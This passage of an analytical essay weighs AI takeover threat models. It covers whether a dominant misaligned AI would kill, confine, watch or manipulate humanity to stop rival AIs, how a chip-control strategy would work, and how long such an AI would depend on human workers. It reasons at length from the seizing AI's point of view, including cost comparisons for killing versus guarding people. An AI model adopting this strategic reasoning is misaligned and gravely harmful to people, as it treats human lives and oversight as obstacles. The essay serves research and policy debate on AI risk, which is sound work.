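An international body would decide which of this research to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit. Countries would agree not to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not make general systems more capable.

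Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training would fail without limits on research, because better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and leaves those below 10^22 unmonitored, a hundredfold gap. If the trend continued, methods would close that gap after *n* years, where

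3^*n* = 100, so *n* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

In a little over four years, someone could use an unmonitored run to match a model that now needs 10^24 operations.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that outlawing the research would reduce the effort devoted to it to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, closing the gap would take 42 to 420 years. Scher calls the guess speculative, and progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

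Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in related fields, punishes violations, and receives reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had done restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, monitoring software on work computers, search warrants, sting operations and AI programs that check code. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects.

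Secrecy, law and force are easier to apply if only a few people have the critical knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Extending monitoring to everyone at the main hardware companies would cover about a million people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

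Small experiments would be hard to find. Scher cites research showing that about half of the new methods behind two leading models needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to locate every cluster that small. Testing an idea at full scale takes more chips and is easier to detect. But AI systems may eventually do most AI research, and a secret project could then use chips and a copied model instead of employing researchers whom inspectors were watching.

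Governments could also abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that it is more dangerous to let a private company build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which might give one to ten people unrivalled power. If superintelligence is likely soon, that is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does not make abuse less likely. Scher warns that without safeguards the measures could lead to political repression and the suppression of legitimate research. In the United States, a ban on publishing would also raise the constitutional question that the Progressive case left open.

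Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Even if governments adopted it, people would keep the papers, programs and models they already have. The agreement would mainly stop researchers from discovering and sharing new methods.

### When suppression can work

Suppression is easiest before a discovery spreads. Szilard's colleagues could withhold a measurement because very few people knew the result. The American government, by contrast, was still trying to control encryption long after the main ideas had appeared in print. It is far too late to suppress the basic methods of AI, but the newest ones may be known only inside a few companies. Even a well-kept secret may soon be discovered by others, as happened when outsiders invented public-key encryption within a few years of GCHQ secretly doing so.

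Hiding the knowledge can matter less when a technology also needs a scarce material. Podvig, a nuclear weapons analyst, told the Associated Press that material was "the key element" for Iran because the rest was reasonably well known. Encryption needed no scarce material, since PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. AI is between these two cases, because a laptop can train a tiny language model but a frontier model needs a great many specialised chips.

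People can also agree not to use what they know. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team used the same basic method to clone monkeys in 2018. Yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Many countries ban human cloning, most scientists oppose it, and few people have much to gain from it.

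Such a norm is less reliable when one person can break it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, despite wide agreement among scientists that it was too early to try. A third gene-edited child was born later, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. Scientists were able to condemn the experiment and keep the norm in place. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, there might be no chance to do that after the first violation.

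## Whether stopping humanity from building AI requires controlling people

Governments have seldom kept a useful idea secret for long, but they have had more success restricting scarce materials. A dominant AI that wanted to prevent rivals could also try to keep people from getting what they need to build them. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, expects it to kill everyone instead, because he thinks that would be easier.

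### Soares's argument

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023 for people who supposed that an AI with no interest in humanity would leave it alone. His first answer is about resources. Such an AI could find other uses for the energy in sunlight and living things, and people would die as a result. He considers this reason sufficient by itself, and adds the danger of a rival as a second one:

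1. People who have built one superintelligence could build another.
2. People alone might be no match for the first, but the second "could in principle be a problem".
3. The AI could make everything it builds robust against any future rival, but killing people would probably be easier.
4. It could also monitor people, but the monitoring would have to work even while they tried to get round it. Killing them would be much easier than that too.
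5. The AI does not care whether people live.

Therefore, it would kill them.

Step 4 comes from a footnote, which ends with the question "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares doesn't quantify any of these downsides. He also doesn't consider letting people live while keeping them from the chips they would need to build AI.

### The cost of leaving people alive

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, replied in the comments that Soares should "talk quantitatively". He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow its expansion, probably by closer to a month than a year. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself from humans and have much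 less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble.

When saving people takes so little, a weak motive could be enough. A trillionth of humanity's yearly output is about $100. Christiano pointed out that most societies would spend far more than that on goals like preserving the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He knew of no plausible account of an AI's psychology that would justify being confident it didn't care about people at all.

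Another participant in the discussion argued that assigning each person several superintelligent guards to monitor them would not take much more energy than that person's body uses.

A rough calculation suggests that guarding every person would take a tiny share of the energy available to an AI that had spread through the solar system, but a large share for one that had only just taken over. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose the guards for each person used ten times as much (an invented figure), so that guarding 8 billion people took 8 trillion watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so an AI that had harnessed all of it would use about one part in 50 trillion on guards. An AI limited to the energy humanity uses today, roughly 20 trillion watts, would need 40 percent of it.

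Christiano also thought weaker systems were more dangerous in this respect. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people nearer to 50 percent than to 1 or 99, partly because a weak AI might find it hard to be sure people were harmless without killing them. He was more worried about wars between AI systems, in which a side that stopped to spare people might lose.

A single comparison brings these costs together. Measure everything as a fraction of the AI's total resources, and let

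- *v* be what living people are worth to the AI, because it cares about them or finds them useful
- *k* be the cost of killing them, including the risk that the attempt goes wrong
- *m* be the cost of guarding them or keeping chips from them
- *r* be the chance that they build a dangerous rival anyway
- *L* be what the AI would lose if they did.

The AI does better by leaving people alive if

*v* + *k* > *m* + *r* × *L*

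If *m* and *r* equal Christiano's limits of 10^−12 and 10^−9, and the AI would lose everything to a rival, so that *L* is 1, then the right-hand side is about a billionth. The leftover risk contributes a thousand times as much to that total as the guards do. An AI that valued living people at slightly more than a billionth of its resources would spare them, even if it could kill them at no loss to itself. Including the resources it would gain from their deaths would at most roughly double that threshold.

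Because guards require so few resources, a very slight reason to keep people alive, or a very slight risk in killing them, could change the result. This doesn't refute Soares, who was writing about a completely indifferent AI. If *v* and *k* are both zero, the AI kills people however few resources the guards require.

Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But it might replace people with a version it liked better, which he counts as killing them. He gave a low probability to people surviving but remaining confined to the solar system with primitive technology.

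In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has since guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. He puts the chance of extinction from an AI's industrial expansion at 15 percent, from an active wish to kill people at 4 percent, and from the takeover itself at 5 percent, which includes killings by an AI that still feels slightly threatened afterwards. Soares's second reason, the danger that people pose to an AI, therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of the extinction risk in this estimate, though Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

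Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. It might care about them slightly, or it might expect others who care about them, such as aliens, to reward it for keeping them alive. A commenter on the post put the chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky reply to this hope in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI's other wishes would distort a slight wish to preserve people. Humans who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause great suffering, and an AI might similarly edit the humans it kept. It might also separate people so that they couldn't harm one another, or move their minds into a computer. They offer these as illustrations and expect the real outcome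 to be stranger.

This dispute is mostly about whether an AI would want people to live. An AI that wanted this even slightly would still have to stop them from building a rival, but it would need to guard every person only if there were no easier way to stop them.

### Taking away something other than knowledge

Building a large AI system takes knowledge, chips, power and organisation all at the same time. Anyone who wants to prevent it only has to take away one of these, and would presumably choose the cheapest:

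cost of prevention = the smallest of (cost of removing the knowledge, cost of withholding the chips, cost of withholding the power, ...)

If knowledge of how to build AI cannot be erased, it is still no harder to withhold the other things people need to build it. A government couldn't make people forget how to drive, but it could keep nearly all of them off the roads by withholding fuel.

The fact that knowledge lasts therefore shows that stopping AI requires controlling people only if nothing else essential to AI is easier to withhold. This is premise 4 of the original argument, but the argument includes no reason to believe it, and the fact that knowledge lasts isn't one. The premise might still be true, depending on how easy the other things are to get.

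The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses a similar question in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they greatly improve how they prevent harm. Nuclear weapons were not such a technology, largely because their materials are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials.

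In that world, governments would struggle to confiscate materials that every household owned. They could try to change what people wanted, but persuading nearly everyone would not be enough. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world, and persuading 99 percent of them would leave 80. Bostrom concludes that protection would require policing that could stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act.

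Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings and alerts human officers when somebody does something suspicious. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. He does not recommend building it, and discusses at length how a government might abuse it.

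Bostrom's reasoning about humans protecting themselves from one another also applies to an AI protecting itself from humans. If a single person could build a dangerous rival on a laptop, the AI would have to watch or restrain everyone who might try. If building one took a hundred specialists and ten thousand chips, the AI could concentrate on the chips. It could also rely more on persuasion, since the few people who still wanted a rival would have to find one another and agree on a plan.

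### Why chips are easier to control than knowledge

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the case for controlling AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They were advising governments, and gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms:

- It is detectable, because a large data centre takes up a lot of land and uses a great deal of power.
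- It is excludable, because an owner can refuse to let others use a chip. Nobody can do that with an idea that is already in print.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast they are.
- Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

Epoch AI tracks the largest data centres without their owners' help, partly from satellite pictures and building permits. An AI with far better sources of information could presumably do this more thoroughly, but a copy of nanochat's 8,000 lines of code on a memory stick in someone's pocket would be much harder to find.

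An older essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, considers what would happen if the world lost either its chip research or its chip factories. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. If all research stopped, factories would keep making chips, but improvements would soon dwindle. If research continued without factories, the essay argues, the knowledge would be "sterile" because people could only make chips by hand in small quantities, and each refinement would make them more expensive.

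The essay also uses cost to show how conspicuous a modern chip factory is. In the mid-2010s, TSMC was planning one that was projected to cost more than $26 billion. The whole Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $25 to $30 billion in 2012 dollars. The essay argues that small, scattered factories could not compete, because chipmakers learn by producing in huge quantities and have to spread their costs over many sales.

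That argument is about commercial chips. People who wanted to escape an AI's control would not care about undercutting TSMC, and might accept slow, very expensive chips. But they would need a lot of them, and slower chips use more energy for the same calculation, so the project would be easier to notice.

A limit on the number of chips in one place also limits how large a model people can train there. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would require inspectors to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its usual top speed, 16 of them would perform about 5.5 × 10^20 a day. A training run of 10^22 operations would take them 18 days, and one of 10^24 would take five years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take the 16 chips about 2,500 years.

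People could evade such a limit by connecting many small clusters over the internet, though the links would be slow and their traffic might reveal the project. They could also run existing models, and an open-weight model on a hidden machine might help anyone planning a rival AI. A limit on compute would therefore have to cover the total number of chips people have as well as the size of each site.

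An AI that cared little about people's convenience could restrict chips much more severely than a government could, although it would need plenty for itself. A government has to let hospitals, banks and phone makers have chips, or do without the services and products that depend on them.

### How long a limit on compute would last

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability, so a compute limit that rules out a dangerous system today may not do so later. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated from models built between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues assumed a similar rate, a threefold fall each year.

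Suppose people can use at most a fraction 1/*R* of the compute that a dangerous system needs today, and that the requirement halves every *h* months. They could then build the system after

*T* = *h* × log2 *R*

where log2 *R* is the number of halvings needed to shrink the requirement by a factor of *R*. If the limit is a thousandth of today's requirement, *R* is 1,000 and log2 *R* is about 10, because ten halvings reduce a number about a thousandfold. With a halving every eight months, the limit lasts about 80 months, or nearly seven years.

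More recently, Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain from shared methods over about 29 months. That is a halving roughly every ten months, which would make the limit last about 100 months. This estimate leaves out techniques that only one company had.

Progress may also be slower for people who have only small computers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, which means the compute needed for the same result halved about every nine months. When they tested the main improvements on small models and added other published ones, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. With a hundredfold gain, the compute needed would have halved about every 20 months. Much of the rest seemed to come from improvements that save more compute the larger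 the model is, above all the switch to the transformer from an earlier design.

| Assumption | Time for the requirement to halve | How long a limit of a thousandth lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast end of Ho and colleagues' range | 5 months | 4 years |
| Their central estimate | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| Shared methods in Mertens and colleagues' data | 10 months | 8 years |
| Slow end of Ho and colleagues' range | 14 months | 12 years |
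| Hundredfold gain over 11 years on small models | 20 months | 17 years |
| Research at a tenth of the usual pace | 80 months | 66 years |
| No further research | Never | Indefinitely |

The 17-year figure probably overstates the delay, since Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were much smaller than a training run at a thousandth of today's frontier scale. But researchers under such a limit would also find fewer improvements because they could not test their ideas on large models, which would lengthen the delay.

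Because *T* depends on the logarithm of *R*, a limit of a millionth would last about 13 years at the central rate, only twice as long as a limit of a thousandth. It would also be far harder to enforce. A millionth of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^20 operations, which eight H100 chips could perform in about two days. An AI trying to prevent that would have to find machines small enough to keep in a cupboard, and might be unable to find them without watching their owners.

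So controlling chips may gradually turn into controlling people. If research continued at the central rate, the AI would have to halve its limit on compute every eight months to keep the same protection, and it would have to look for smaller and smaller machines. Producing a given ability must take some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows how low that is, and it might be well below what a home computer can do in a month. The AI could avoid the problem by stopping research as well, but that would mean interfering with what people study and discuss.

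Existing chips would also wear out. AI chips last about five to seven years in use, according to AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI. If people could not make new ones, many of the chips in regular use today would fail before a thousandfold limit ran out. Unused chips in storage might last much longer.

All these figures assume that a rival only has to reach a fixed level, such as that of today's best models. But a dominant AI would probably be improving too, and would have nearly all the world's compute. If people matched today's best models seven years from now, the dominant AI might be so far ahead that their system posed no danger to it. Withholding chips therefore looks better than the table suggests, though Soares could answer that any remaining risk is still a reason for an indifferent AI to kill people.

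### What counts as controlling people

A dominant AI would have at least five ways to prevent a human-built rival, and they would affect people's lives very differently.

| Measure | What people could still do | Is it control of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Nothing | It removes them |
| Confining | Live as they liked within certain places | Yes |
| Watching | Almost anything except work towards a rival | Yes, if the AI steps in |
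| Persuading | Whatever they wanted, but few would want a rival | Only if the AI deceives or manipulates them |
| Denying the means | Anything that does not need large amounts of compute | Mostly only of people who try to get the chips |

Monitoring people would not by itself stop them from building a rival AI. The AI doing the monitoring would also have to act on what it saw, so monitoring always comes with the threat of some other measure. If the AI interfered only with people who began a forbidden project, most people might never notice, much as a law against counterfeiting does not affect someone who never tries to print money, but they would still have lost their privacy and any say in the rules.

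Persuasion is harder to classify because it can be honest or manipulative. A doctor who convinces a patient to stop smoking by explaining the risks is not controlling the patient, but an AI that invented evidence or exploited people's fears would be controlling them. Honest persuasion might have some success, since many people already think building a superintelligence is a bad idea. But it would have to work on every new generation, and once the compute required had become small, a few determined people might be enough to defeat it.

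Denying people the means of building AI also takes some force, because someone has to guard the chip factories and stop people from building new ones. But governments already restrict fissile material in a similar way, and few people would say that this amounts to controlling the whole population. People don't need fissile material to get food, company or a good novel. Losing nearly all their computers would be much worse, because modern hospitals, farms and banks depend on them.

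The original argument uses "control" in both premise 4 and the conclusion, and it is valid only if the word means the same thing in both. If "control" includes locking up the chips, premise 4 is easier to accept, but the conclusion then says only that the AI would restrict certain equipment. If it means governing what every person does, the conclusion is as alarming as it sounds, but premise 4 is probably false for as long as a dangerous rival needs a great many chips.

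Confinement could also range from keeping people off other planets, which would hardly change most lives at present, to keeping them in guarded settlements, which would change their whole way of life. A commenter replying to Soares thought that a very powerful AI could do without imposing even the milder restrictions. It could give people a small share of resources and let them keep advanced technology without much risk to itself.

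### The people an AI would need

A newly dominant AI might depend on some of the same people who could build a rival. AI Impacts makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth suddenly falling over dead. The essay argues that if everyone died in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself.

AI systems run on electricity from power stations that people operate and repair. Worn-out chips need replacing, and making new ones depends heavily on skills that engineers haven't written down. In the comparison above, *k* would be enormous, because killing people would destroy what the AI needed to keep running.

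The AI might be able to learn all these skills, but it could not be confident in them without testing them. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on untested abilities. Testing them beforehand would also be risky. The essay suggests that people would notice an AI making its own chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would discover that it was lying about its goals.

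The AI could also try to force or persuade the workers to cooperate until it had learned their skills. AI Impacts thinks this would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because there are so many workers in so many countries. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its survival. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power or prevent rivals.

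A reader objected in the comments that the author had not seriously tried to imagine solving these problems from the AI's position and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. For example, the AI could act before mastering every trade if it had stored enough spare parts to last until it had learned them all. Such solutions would shorten the time an AI depended on people, but would not eliminate it.

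Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* about how soon that period could end. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who writes about AI. They discuss what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a set of AI systems, robots, mines, power plants and factories that could maintain itself and grow even if every human died.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that such a system will exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median guess is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on his experience with simpler machines, such as the delivery robots he reported on in about 2020, which carried lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later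 the company had grown a lot, but the robots were still far from common.

Lee expects humanoid robots to take even longer. Human hands have a fine sense of touch, and human bodies can work for decades and heal their own cuts, while a robot that needs repair every week may cost more than it earns. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their software, which could improve faster than their motors and joints. She also thinks very advanced AI might find a quite different technology that makes humanoid robots unnecessary.

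They also disagree about unwritten skill. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings prevent a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra gives two reasons why AI might not face the same delay. Companies can profit from training AI to do these jobs, so it may already have the skills by then. It may also become so good at learning from books and experiments that it could start badly and soon improve.

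Her first reason depends on what companies choose to automate. Lee doubts that replacing the remaining workers would make a chip factory run much faster, and argues that it is usually cheaper to automate nearly all of a job and keep a person for the rest. Cotra replies that AI companies want far more chips than TSMC can make. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, points out that the United States also lacks enough people with the right training. Lee and Cotra could both be right if companies automate the profitable jobs first and leave many unusual ones, such as mending a cable in a crawl space or freeing a jammed machine at a mine in Chile.

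Cotra guesses that sustaining the present population of AI systems takes tens of millions of people. That number could fall long before AI can do without people entirely. She suggests that an AI might direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, using their physical labor but not their expertise. Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but thinks it would still take tens of millions of people because the work is spread across so many places.

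An AI that depended on human workers could not keep chips away from everyone. The people who made and maintained its hardware would have access to it, and many would understand it well enough to help build a rival AI. The AI would have to watch these workers closely or give them good reasons to stay loyal. This would be control of people even in the narrow sense of the word, but only of a workforce rather than all of humanity.

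Robots would replace those workers, removing one of the AI's reasons to keep people alive. They would also make it easier to keep people away from chips, since no human would have to enter a chip factory. By then, the AI might have so many resources that guarding people would take only a tiny share of them. The danger could be greater earlier, when the AI could survive with the help of a small group but was still weak enough to fear everyone else. Cotra is particularly concerned about the point at which the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because it could then rely on a small group that it had coerced or that had joined it willingly.
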